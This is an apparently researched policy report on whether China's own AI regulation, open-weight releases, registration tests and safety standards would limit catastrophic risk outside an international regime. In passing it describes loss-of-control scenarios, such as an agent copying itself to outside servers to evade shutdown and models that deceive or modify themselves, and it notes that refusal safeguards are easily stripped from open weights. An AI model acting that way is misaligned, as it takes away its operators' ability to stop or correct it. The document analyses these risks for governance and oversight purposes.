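# Whether China's own AI safety practices would limit catastrophic risk if China stayed outside an international regime

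## China's AI developers, regulators and safety bodies

China has the largest group of advanced AI developers outside the United States. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with "formidable capabilities" in coding, reasoning and agentic work, in which a model completes multi-step tasks by itself. Their best models trail the best American ones by months. Any plan for international rules on such models must account for China, including the possibility that it stays outside because other states exclude it or Beijing declines to join.

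Under the usual proposal for an international regime on frontier AI, states would agree to binding rules for frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time), and a common body would monitor or verify compliance. If the regime began without China, its inspectors would have no authority over Chinese companies. The danger from those companies would then depend on the laws China's regulators enforce, the promises its companies keep, and the safety research and testing its laboratories carry out. China's absence would matter little if these practices kept the risk low, but if they failed, member states would be restricting their own companies while a comparable danger grew outside the rules.

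Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm. One form is misuse, in which people use a model to cause the harm. For example, a small group with little training in biology might get from a model the step-by-step help it needs to make a dangerous pathogen. The other form is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop or correct. An AI agent that manages a company's servers might copy itself to outside machines and keep running after its operators try to shut it down. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) lists both pathogen development and escape from human control among the harms that Chinese AI could spread beyond China. The two forms call for different precautions because misuse depends heavily on who can get hold of a model and what it will refuse to do, while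 loss of control depends more on how the developer trains and supervises the system. Loss of control could also begin inside the company before any public release.

### Open weights

Many leading Chinese developers release the weights of their models for free, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. Weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines and train it further for their own purposes, without an account or any contact with the developer. This suits a bank that wants to keep its data in house, or a country that can't afford to train a model from scratch.

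Releasing a model's weights also removes most of the developer's control. A company that offers a model only through its own website can filter requests, ban suspicious users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It can do none of this for copies that others run themselves, and it cannot recall those copies. The released model still has its trained habit of refusing harmful requests, but users can often remove that easily, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. DeepSeek acknowledged that these safeguards would be lost in a December 2026 policy, which requires it to test open-weight candidates without service-level safeguards because outsiders could run them that way, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

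Chinese open-weight models are also used outside China. They have passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, according to a count by China's industry ministry reported in People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Some hosting companies run DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models on servers in the United States and Europe, according to ifeng Tech's *MiniMax M4上线* (2026). A regime without China would therefore have Chinese models running in its members' territory from the start, whatever rules it set for members' own developers.

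### The main developers

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, became famous in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Its release list shows V4-Pro in August 2026, V4.1-Flash in September and a revised V4.1-Flash in October. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that the company distributes V4 openly, and Hedlin lists V4.1-Flash among the most capable open-weight models.

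Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. In July 2026 it released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). In October it released an upgraded Kimi and deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). By late November it had published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily called the world's largest open model.

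Z.ai, which many sources still call Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University. In November 2026 it launched GLM-5.4, and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, launched Qwen4-Max. The state news agency Xinhua mentions both in its review of the month, *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026). Z.ai had already released the weights of the preceding versions, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Alibaba has also released open models. Its Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters in the full version, was on Hedlin's list of open models by September, and TechNode reported that the company opened a much smaller Qwen4 model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in early December.

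Shanghai-based MiniMax launched M4, a model with about 2.74 trillion parameters, in the first days of December 2026. ifeng Tech reported that customers could use it immediately through MiniMax's own services, and that the company promised to release the weights but gave no date. Founder Yan Junjie gave M4 a score of 50 out of 100, blamed a shortage of computing power and said a stronger version would come soon, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026).

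The two remaining large companies rely less on open release. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sells its Doubao language models mainly as a service. Through 2025 it kept the strongest models closed and published weights only for smaller ones. It released its video generator Seedance 2.5 in July 2026 (Liu, 2026, *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*). Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, builds the Hunyuan models and published the weights of several in 2024 and 2025.

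China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis that covered these seven developers, the search company Baidu and the start-up StepFun. The survey found that the nine had together released 857 models since 2021. Examining each release for catastrophic risk would be a large task for a regulator.

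### Regulators, testers and laboratories

No single agency in Beijing is in charge of AI safety, though the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) comes closest. Ng explains in *AI Policy in China*, a talk from late 2024, that the CAC is a Communist Party organ that polices online content and has led the writing of China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. A company must register a chatbot with the CAC before offering it to the Chinese public.

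The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is responsible for growing the industry. It helps carry out the government's "AI+" initiative, which aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and new-generation smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence service, works against foreign spies and guards political order at home, and it has begun to speak publicly about AI. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, in March 2026 the MSS published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for users of OpenClaw, an AI agent program with a lobster as its emblem, and warned that the program could spread misinformation.

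In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2026), an American think tank focused on technological rivalry with China, places the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the Ministry of State Security (MSS) in a "control" camp and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) in a "speed" camp. SCSP concedes that the camps overlap, since MIIT, for instance, helped issue the rules on labelling AI-generated content. The division is still useful because it shows that neither camp's main job is to address catastrophic risk.

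Bodies under the regulators do the more technical work. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes AI safety standards and guidance under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers it the most influential AI standards body in China. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, tests models that companies voluntarily submit. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an invitation to register for the year's first batch of tests. CAICT also leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), through which Chinese companies made safety commitments in December 2024.

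Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, does some of the Chinese work closest to what Western researchers mean by frontier safety. Its risk framework has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that developers should not cross. The laboratory also promotes the AI-45° Law, the idea that safety should rise in step with capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. Its director chairs TC260's group on AI safety, with a vice-chair from CAICT, according to AI Safety in China, so the laboratory has a direct way to influence national standards. The laboratory and CAICT also belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found in 2025 that the association itself did not test models.

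Much of what English-speaking readers know about this subject comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works only on AI safety and governance and calls itself a "social enterprise". Concordia, where Ng works, publishes the AI Safety in China newsletter and an annual report on the state of the field. In July 2026 it launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, on which it runs its own safety tests of leading models. Concordia has no official powers. SCSP judges that the whole Chinese community concerned with frontier risks, official and unofficial, has far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

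### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, which in English mostly concerns accidents and unintended harm, and security, which concerns enemies. In official use it also includes political security, and with it the Communist Party's hold on power. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, renders the word as "Safety/Security" in the title of a CAICT study, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

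Chinese announcements are easy to misread because *anquan* is such a broad term. When a Chinese company reports that its model has passed an *anquan* assessment, the assessors may have checked that the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, that it avoids forbidden accounts of Chinese history, or that it does not leak users' data. Singer and colleagues found that CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence tested for problems ranging from outputs that the government considers harmful to the national image to advice on creating dangerous chemicals. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* on a state-led safety benchmark that dealt with concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

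Senior officials use *anquan* in the same wide sense. In September 2026, the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, published a signed essay that set out six categories of AI risk. The first was political security, meaning the risk that hostile forces use synthetic video and automated accounts to turn the public against the state. According to SCSP, his remedies included stronger Party leadership and tighter control of online information, and he did not propose slowing development. Official texts, including the 2023 regulation on generative AI, commonly pair *anquan* with development as goals to pursue together.

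China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) concludes that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". That is a fair objection to censorship in the name of safety, but it does not settle whether China would limit catastrophic risk, since a government can want censored chatbots and also want its laboratories to keep control of their systems. Any Chinese document on *anquan* (safety or security) is best judged by the risks that officials or companies have to act on.

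### Binding rules, standards, guidance and promises

The consequences for a company that ignores the document matter just as much. Chinese texts on AI safety fall into four kinds, which English-language reports often fail to distinguish.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI are legally binding, and they let the authorities order a company to correct or suspend its service. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, also has a clause on AI, but according to AI Safety in China, the clause adds no new legal requirements.

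A technical standard sets out how to do something, such as test a model's answers or mark AI-generated images. Most Chinese AI standards are officially voluntary, but a standard can become close to compulsory once a regulator relies on it. For example, Ng writes that companies must assess their own services before they register, and that by 2024 those assessments largely followed a technical document from TC260. She argues more broadly that regulators could use these self-assessments to address graver risks, by asking developers to add tests for whether a model helps with biological weapons.

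Official guidance sets out the authorities' priorities for companies and lower officials, but there is no penalty for ignoring it. The main example is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which first appeared in 2024 and reached version 3.0 in September 2026. The CAC has been slow to add binding law since its rules on generative AI, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the framework's regular updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence in the meantime. Such guidance can later become a standard or a regulation.

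The AIIA commitments of December 2024 and DeepSeek's policy on releasing weights are voluntary promises by the companies themselves. A company that breaks such a promise may lose some reputation, if outsiders can tell. On the day DeepSeek's policy became news, ifeng Tech said it was still unclear how the company would carry it out or when it would disclose any test results.

The authorities' choice between these instruments gives some indication of their priorities. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes two decisions from 2026. The authorities issued a binding ban on virtual romantic partners for children. For AI agents, the systems most relevant to loss of control, TC260 produced a research report that proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years.

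## Three answers to whether China's own safeguards are enough

Analysts interpret this mixture of law, guidance and promises in three ways. The most favourable view is that a powerful state that fears disorder already oversees every Chinese developer and would prevent the worst outcomes for its own sake. Critics reply that the state designed its rules to protect the Communist Party's control of information, so the rules do little about pathogens or runaway systems. Several researchers who follow Chinese safety work closely think it is real but immature, and could become a basis for agreement with other countries. If they are right, the harm from leaving China out of a regime also depends on whether exclusion would slow that work.

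### A substantial check

No author appears to defend this whole answer. Graham Webster, who edits Stanford's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, comes closest in an August 2026 essay for Tech Policy Press. But he was asking whether Beijing would restrict open-weight models, and he did not conclude that China's exclusion would matter less. Anyone making the full case has to combine his premises with statements by Chinese leaders and companies.

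The case begins with the state's power over companies. Webster writes that the government can certainly stop companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means", so officials would not have to wait for a new law. He infers that officials found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, since Beijing could have prevented all three releases but did not.

Companies must also register a public AI service before launch, which gives officials a routine chance to intervene. Ng suggests that officials could add tests at that stage to see whether a model helps with biological weapons. Daniel Remler, who is highly critical of the Chinese system in *Red Lines*, notes that the rules also give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Webster says China's developing rules extend from training data to the finished online service. Officials could therefore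 require developers to keep dangerous information out of the training data, or to train the model to refuse certain requests, and still allow the release.

On this view, Beijing would use these powers because China's leaders fear disorder. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping spoke of the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The line opens the collection of Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that studies how humans might lose control of AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

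China also has self-interested reasons to control its AI. Webster suggests that China could face recriminations like those over Covid if people blamed a Chinese model for a cyber catastrophe, and that attackers might also use the model against critical Chinese systems. An August 2025 opinion piece, stored on Longterm Wiki (2025), argues that moving fast requires control, and cites Ding Xuexiang, China's top technology official, in support.

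The remaining premise concerns timing. Webster reports a consensus in Silicon Valley that the leading open Chinese models are roughly six months behind the leading American ones. Several Chinese experts have told him that Americans will probably be the first to encounter any unexpected danger from AI systems. If an American model escaped from its developer's test servers in January, a Chinese model of similar ability might not be ready until the summer, which would give officials in Beijing time to block its release or demand a specific fix. Webster adds that expecting such a warning may make officials more relaxed about open releases in the meantime.

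In February 2026, industry insiders said that Chinese firms were already mitigating AI risks in their own way and shouldn't be judged through a Western lens, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*. Their statement isn't evidence that the firms are doing so, but a company that publishes nothing may still be working on safety. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results.

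If all these premises hold, China would stop its own most dangerous releases even outside the regime, and its absence would weaken the regime less than it first appears.

The case is more convincing about whether the state could act than about when it would. Webster expects officials to curb open releases only when risks that they cannot mitigate outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. They would weigh the risks to China, so they might allow a release that mainly endangered other countries. Following American companies is also a limited advantage, because Beijing can learn only from accidents that become known outside those companies, and the lesson would come too late for any Chinese weights already in circulation. Power over releases also offers little protection against a system that escapes before its developer has tried to release it.

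### A weak check aimed at other things

Channing Lee, writing for SCSP in September 2026, distinguishes control from safety. Lee says the American debate is about safety versus speed, while China's main debate is about control versus speed. Americans debate how fast capabilities should advance when people's ability to evaluate and secure them lags behind. They focus on the model, including whether it could escape human oversight and how much evidence a developer should need before deploying it. In China, the officials concerned with control worry that the spread of AI will weaken the Party's command over information, data and social order. Those concerned with speed want people and businesses to adopt AI faster, and local officials have their own incentives to build computing centres and show high adoption.

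Chen Yixin warned in a September essay that a convincing fake of a senior leader could trigger unrest. A filter that catches such a fake would not stop a model from giving good advice on making a pathogen, a risk that could go almost unnoticed in this debate.

Companies respond to the same priorities. Lee accepts that their safety work is real, but argues that a Chinese developer's most immediate constraint is usually the risk of breaking content rules, especially on politically sensitive subjects, because a violation can jeopardise its future business. A manager with one safety team and a launch date would have good reason to have the team work first on preventing forbidden political answers. Lee also finds little sign of support for restraint in the army's public doctrine.

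According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that humans could lose control of artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities). The think tank ranked this a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered loss of control unlikely in the near term.

Remler goes further than Lee and calls China's AI governance framework "an instrument of political control". He points to rules from 2022 and 2023 that require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values" and refuse to produce content that "subverts state power". The 2025 version of the official AI Safety Governance Framework listed "challenges to existing social order" among its safety risks. China Media Project found the same pattern in standards that the CAC released in March 2025 in the name of AI safety. The standards had been in preparation since at least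 February 2024, so companies that signed the industry's safety commitments in December 2024 already knew what the regulator meant by "AI safety".

Critics within China are poorly placed to push for anything broader. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that the debate is quiet because of "control, not consent". A Chinese company that cuts corners on safety has less to fear from journalists, campaigners and former employees than an American one does, so more depends on what the regulator chooses to ask of it.

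Remler's other main argument is that the state itself can be a source of danger. The 2017 National Intelligence Law compels organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and he argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the Party. The state's power to stop a release, which the favourable case treats as a safeguard, would offer no protection if the state wanted to use the model for a cyberattack.

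He also disagrees with those who are reassured by China's lag. A Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself threatens the United States even if an American system is better, so he wants governments to judge Chinese models by what they can do. The argument is persuasive for misuse. If a criminal group attacks a hospital network with a downloaded model, the existence of a stronger model in California doesn't help the hospital unless its defenders have used the months of lead time to fix their software.

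If China stayed outside an international regime, its own practices would leave most catastrophic risk unaddressed, but they could look reassuring from abroad because so many of them are labeled "safety".

This case is less complete on loss of control. Remler leaves uncontrolled autonomous behaviour largely to other researchers, and several of the risks he counts, such as censorship and economic dependence, are serious but not catastrophic in themselves. Lee concedes that Chinese policy does consider loss of control. Political control and control over machines also overlap, because a Party that tolerates no independent centre of power has reason to fear a system that nobody can switch off.

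It is harder to say whether that fear leads to technical precautions. Arcesati notes in DigiChina that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Even after Xi's speech, she found it unclear whether China's leaders shared foreign safety researchers' worry about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

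### Real but immature

Elmgren, Singer and Guest gave a more hopeful answer in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers in October 2025. They found that Chinese testing had taken a significant step forward that summer, when Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks and an analysis that applied it to Chinese and foreign models. Before then, Chinese researchers had done little on strategic deception by AI systems or on the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The new work covered similar risks to British and American evaluations and used similar methods, and the laboratory used Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI safety institute. Good practice can therefore reach China without a treaty when local institutions adopt methods from abroad.

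The three authors were equally direct about the limits of China's safeguards. In 2024 a major Communist Party meeting called for an "AI safety supervision system", and many observers expected a national institute that would test frontier models. But the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. The authors judged China's safety field far less mature than America's in both technical work and policy, and concluded that frontier safety was a lower priority than AI development and economic growth.

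Developments since then fit that description fairly well. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Bowen, the chair of TC260's new AI safety group, called at its first meeting in March 2026 for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising one another's evaluation results. In October, ByteDance's Seed research team announced plans for a department devoted to safety and alignment. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) described it as the first such department at a Chinese frontier laboratory. That is progress, but if this is the first, some of the world's most capable developers had worked for years without one.

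Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers an explanation for the trend in DigiChina's collection. She says that when Chinese models lagged well behind, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought rules on applications were enough. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, she sees a more proactive attitude in Beijing, though she leaves open whether action will follow. If she is right, officials may put off preparing because of the same lag that gives them time to react.

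Members of this group later explained why they don't regard domestic practice as a replacement for agreement. In April 2026 Elmgren travelled to Shanghai and Beijing with two other American policy specialists to discuss loss of control. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) concluded in *Ahead of Beijing* that there was a basis for structured dialogue, and argued that AI presents risks that neither country can manage alone. If they are right, even excellent domestic safeguards would not be enough in either country.

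Matt Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, puts more weight on what each country does at home. He calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government would reduce the risks from its own AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and binding agreements would be "a bonus rather than the immediate goal". The two sides would also share methods, such as tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operator. Such exchanges could also help a rival build better models. As a rule of thumb, Sheehan suggests that Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

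Sheehan values China's regulatory experience more than Remler does. He accepts that the early rules served to control information, but points out that regulators have since used the same tools to require labels on AI-generated content, restrict companion chatbots and begin work on safeguards for AI agents. He also admits that safety in parallel might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

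On this view, exclusion could itself do damage. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, called for slower frontier development and tighter controls on chip exports to China. China's foreign ministry called his essay "fearmongering", and state media described the plan as a thinly veiled attempt to shut China out of international AI governance. Looking beyond the official reaction, Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found more scepticism about a slowdown than outright rejection. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told them they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. These people would probably find it harder to win support at home for a safety measure if their colleagues saw it as part of a plan to contain China.

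The weak point of this answer is its expectation that immature institutions will mature. The Carnegie Endowment describes 2017 to early 2020 as a "Go-Go Era" of state planning, heavy investment and minimal regulation in Chinese AI. The government could put growth first again if it thought China was falling behind.

### Where the answers part

Much of the disagreement is about what Chinese law requires companies to test. The assessment before launch greatly strengthens the case that China's safeguards are enough if it covers catastrophic risks, but adds very little if it mainly covers forbidden political content. Lu describes the current requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose models used in chatbots and other products, as modest.

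Lee notes that the CAC's latest governance framework recognises catastrophic risks from both loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology. The dispute is over whether the framework, which carries no penalties, changes what developers do.

The companies' own promises matter most to those who see Chinese practice as immature but growing, because they take the promises as a sign that China and other countries are converging. Three authors in AI Frontiers named compliance as a key indicator of how seriously China takes safety, and they judged it inadequate at the time. If companies ignore promises they wrote themselves, any real check has to come from the state.

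Safety research raises a similar problem, because Shanghai AI Laboratory can publish a careful framework while another developer trains its next model without consulting it. This is likely because China's frontier-risk community is institutionally weak. ByteDance's new department sits inside a company that builds frontier models, so whether its staff can delay a launch will be a useful test.

Tests of the models themselves can show whether safeguards work, and the results may differ for misuse and loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported as its main finding that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. That trend could reassure someone worried mostly about criminals using chatbots, unless the criminals can download the weights and remove the safeguards. It gives no reassurance about loss of control.

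The favourable case depends most heavily on whether Beijing would stop a dangerous release. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that officials may introduce "tiered governance" to balance the benefits and risks of open weights. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected Xi's July speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can release. But officials may restrict models for other reasons. Arcesati could not tell whether talk of limiting foreign access to Chinese models came from concern about alignment or from a wish to keep valuable technology at home. Restrictions meant to keep valuable technology at home might happen to keep a dangerous model out of foreign hands, but officials would have no reason to apply them to a dangerous model with little commercial value.

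Finally, foreign governments need some way to tell whether any of this is happening. Critics described in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* expect Beijing to use talks as "performative cover" for objections to export controls, and the article notes that verification would be difficult under any agreement. Sheehan agrees that American officials can't just trust Chinese assurances. But he thinks detailed discussion would show whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a risk and worked to guard against it, which is useful evidence even though it doesn't guarantee action. He warns that without such information, leaders on each side will assume the other is sacrificing safety in a reckless race. Effective Chinese safeguards that nobody abroad could observe would therefore reduce the danger from Chinese models but give other countries little reason to slow down.

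## What registration tests before an AI service opens to the public

Registration is the closest Chinese law comes to requiring a safety test of an AI model. The duty to register comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The Measures took effect that August and are still the main binding rules on chatbots and image generators.

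### Which services must register

Article 2 applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. This includes companies that offer a model through an API, which lets other programmers use the model in their own software.

Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation" to carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm with the CAC. Officials had already used this phrase in rules on recommendation algorithms, which have applied to news feeds and short-video apps since March 2022, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). The wording suited news feeds, which can spread a rumour to millions of people in an afternoon. For generative AI, it makes the duty to file depend on a service's potential influence on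 the public, regardless of how capable the model is at biology or hacking.

Article 2 also exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI but have "not provided generative AI services to the domestic public". A laboratory can therefore train and study a model without filing anything. So can a bank that runs one for its own staff, or a developer that sells access exclusively to customers abroad. A developer can also have its strongest model work on the company's own code, with access to its servers, for months before any public launch. A loss of control could begin during such internal use, and the Measures require no assessment of it.

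Some of the people who advise on Chinese AI law regard the exemptions as a strength. Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting of two proposed AI laws, wrote an article in *Science* with Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek and others. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, they argued that China had helped innovation by regulating service providers and exempting research and open-source release. But they acknowledged possible "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models, and recommended more caution with frontier models.

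### How a chatbot gets through

A Chinese start-up that has trained its own language model and wants to open a chatbot to the public would work from rules written by the committee TC260. TC260 published the original version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, as a technical document in February 2024. In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November. Some of the companies that take the test helped draft the standard, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax. The main sample sizes and pass marks are the same in both versions.

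Testing begins with the training data. Before the start-up collects text from a website, its staff check a random sample, and they cannot use the site if more than 5 per cent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information". They check again after downloading, then filter all the data. For the assessment, people read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 per cent must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the whole collection, and at least 98 per cent of that must be clean. According to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Chinese industry analysts call the approach "safe in, safe out", since a model that isn't trained on forbidden material should be less likely to produce it. The list of risks a company must filter for does not mention laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses, though the company could use the same routine to remove them.

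The start-up also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords for catching forbidden material, which its staff update at least weekly. They write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. For the main test, they draw at least 1,000 questions at random and put them to the model. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks listed in the standard. People grade one round of answers, and software grades another. The test applies to the model's raw output, so the start-up can't rely on a separate filter to catch bad answers.

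Two smaller question banks test refusals. The first has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including questions on China's political system, history and national heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent. Without the second bank, a cautious company could pass by programming its model to avoid politics entirely.

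The start-up may do all this itself or hire an outside assessor. If it does the work itself, the 2024 document requires signatures from the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. A company that misses some requirements can still submit a report if it explains the failures and how it plans to fix them.

The application then goes to the provincial office of the CAC. The consultancy Tech Jack Solutions says the application mainly contains a form, the self-assessment, the keyword list, the question banks and the rules for data labelers, and estimates that the whole process takes three to six months. According to Concordia AI, officials must have access to the model before launch so they can check its performance themselves, and both the provincial office and the national CAC must approve it. Another company that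 later builds an app on the registered model through an API goes through a lighter procedure with the provincial office alone.

Registration covers the service as it was when it was registered. The company must have a procedure for retesting after an important upgrade, but under the standard it runs those tests itself. Leading Chinese developers now replace their models every few months, so the company may do much of the testing over a service's life.

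### What a passing model may still get wrong

A model can give 100 unsafe answers to 1,000 questions and pass. It can also answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. The training data can pass with 160 bad items among the 4,000 that human readers check. The test questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so an ordinary user would see far fewer. This tolerance is reasonable for most of the risks on the list. If a chatbot sometimes insults people from a particular province when users bait it, the harm is limited and the company can correct it later.

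The same tolerance would be much too high for help with a biological weapon, because one good answer could be enough. Suppose a model only just passes the refusal test, and each rewording of a forbidden question has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through. Someone who tries 14 rewordings then has about a 51 per cent chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled attacker would probably need fewer. The 2024 document required companies to act against users who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day, for example by suspending their service. The 2025 standard lets each company choose the number. Neither limit affects someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machine.

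The 90 per cent pass mark also applies to all kinds of risk combined. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on the promotion of terrorism or extremism, so a random draw of 1,000 would include about 25. A model that answered all 25 unsafely would lose 2.5 percentage points and could still pass. If TC260 added a category for biological weapons on the same terms, a model could fail every question in it and still be released to the public.

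### The risks on the list

The 31 risks fall into five groups. The right-hand column gives the minimum number of questions a company must write for each group, calculated from the minimum for each risk. The minimums add up to 1,130, and the company decides how to distribute the other 870.

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values (8) | Subversion of state power; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism and instability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity or pornography; false and harmful information; other illegal content | 400 |
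| Discrimination (9) | Ethnicity; belief; nationality; region; gender; age; occupation; health; other kinds | 450 |
| Commercial violations (5) | Intellectual property; business ethics; trade secrets; unfair competition; other kinds | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights (7) | Physical or mental health; likeness; reputation; honour; privacy; personal information; other rights | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services such as medicine or critical infrastructure (2) | Grossly inaccurate content; content too unreliable to help the user | 40 |

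No item on the list names biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. An assessor could fit some dangerous requests under the broader headings, such as a question about making a nerve agent under illegal content or threats to someone's health, or a question about bombs under terrorism. But a company can meet every minimum without writing any questions about how to make a pathogen or break into a power grid.

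Loss of control doesn't fit anywhere on the list, because each item describes something a piece of content can contain or get wrong. A model might answer all 2,000 questions politely and lawfully and still evade a shutdown when it runs as an agent. To find out whether it would, testers have to give the model tools and a task and watch what it does.

In 2024, TC260 warned providers about these dangers in the general provisions of its technical document. It told them to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It gave them no test or pass mark for any of this. The warning does not appear in the main clauses of the 2025 standard or in its list of risks. This may be a matter of drafting style, since a formal standard has little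 room for general warnings, but an assessor working only from the current requirements has even less reason to consider catastrophic risks.

The 2025 standard added a requirement that developers regularly inspect models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when it receives a particular input. These inspections help guard against sabotage. They also require developers to look for bad behaviour that ordinary questions would not reveal, a skill they would need for serious work on loss of control.

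### How close the system is to licensing

Analysts disagree on whether the procedure amounts to a licence. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes two leading scholars on the question. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who had observed that many firms only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices, without obtaining a licence. Matt Sheehan thought that regulators had in practice begun to treat registration more like licensing. Concordia AI also says that the process "resembles a licensing regime". Sheehan's description seems more accurate for a large public chatbot if the company needs two approvals before launch and officials can try the model first.

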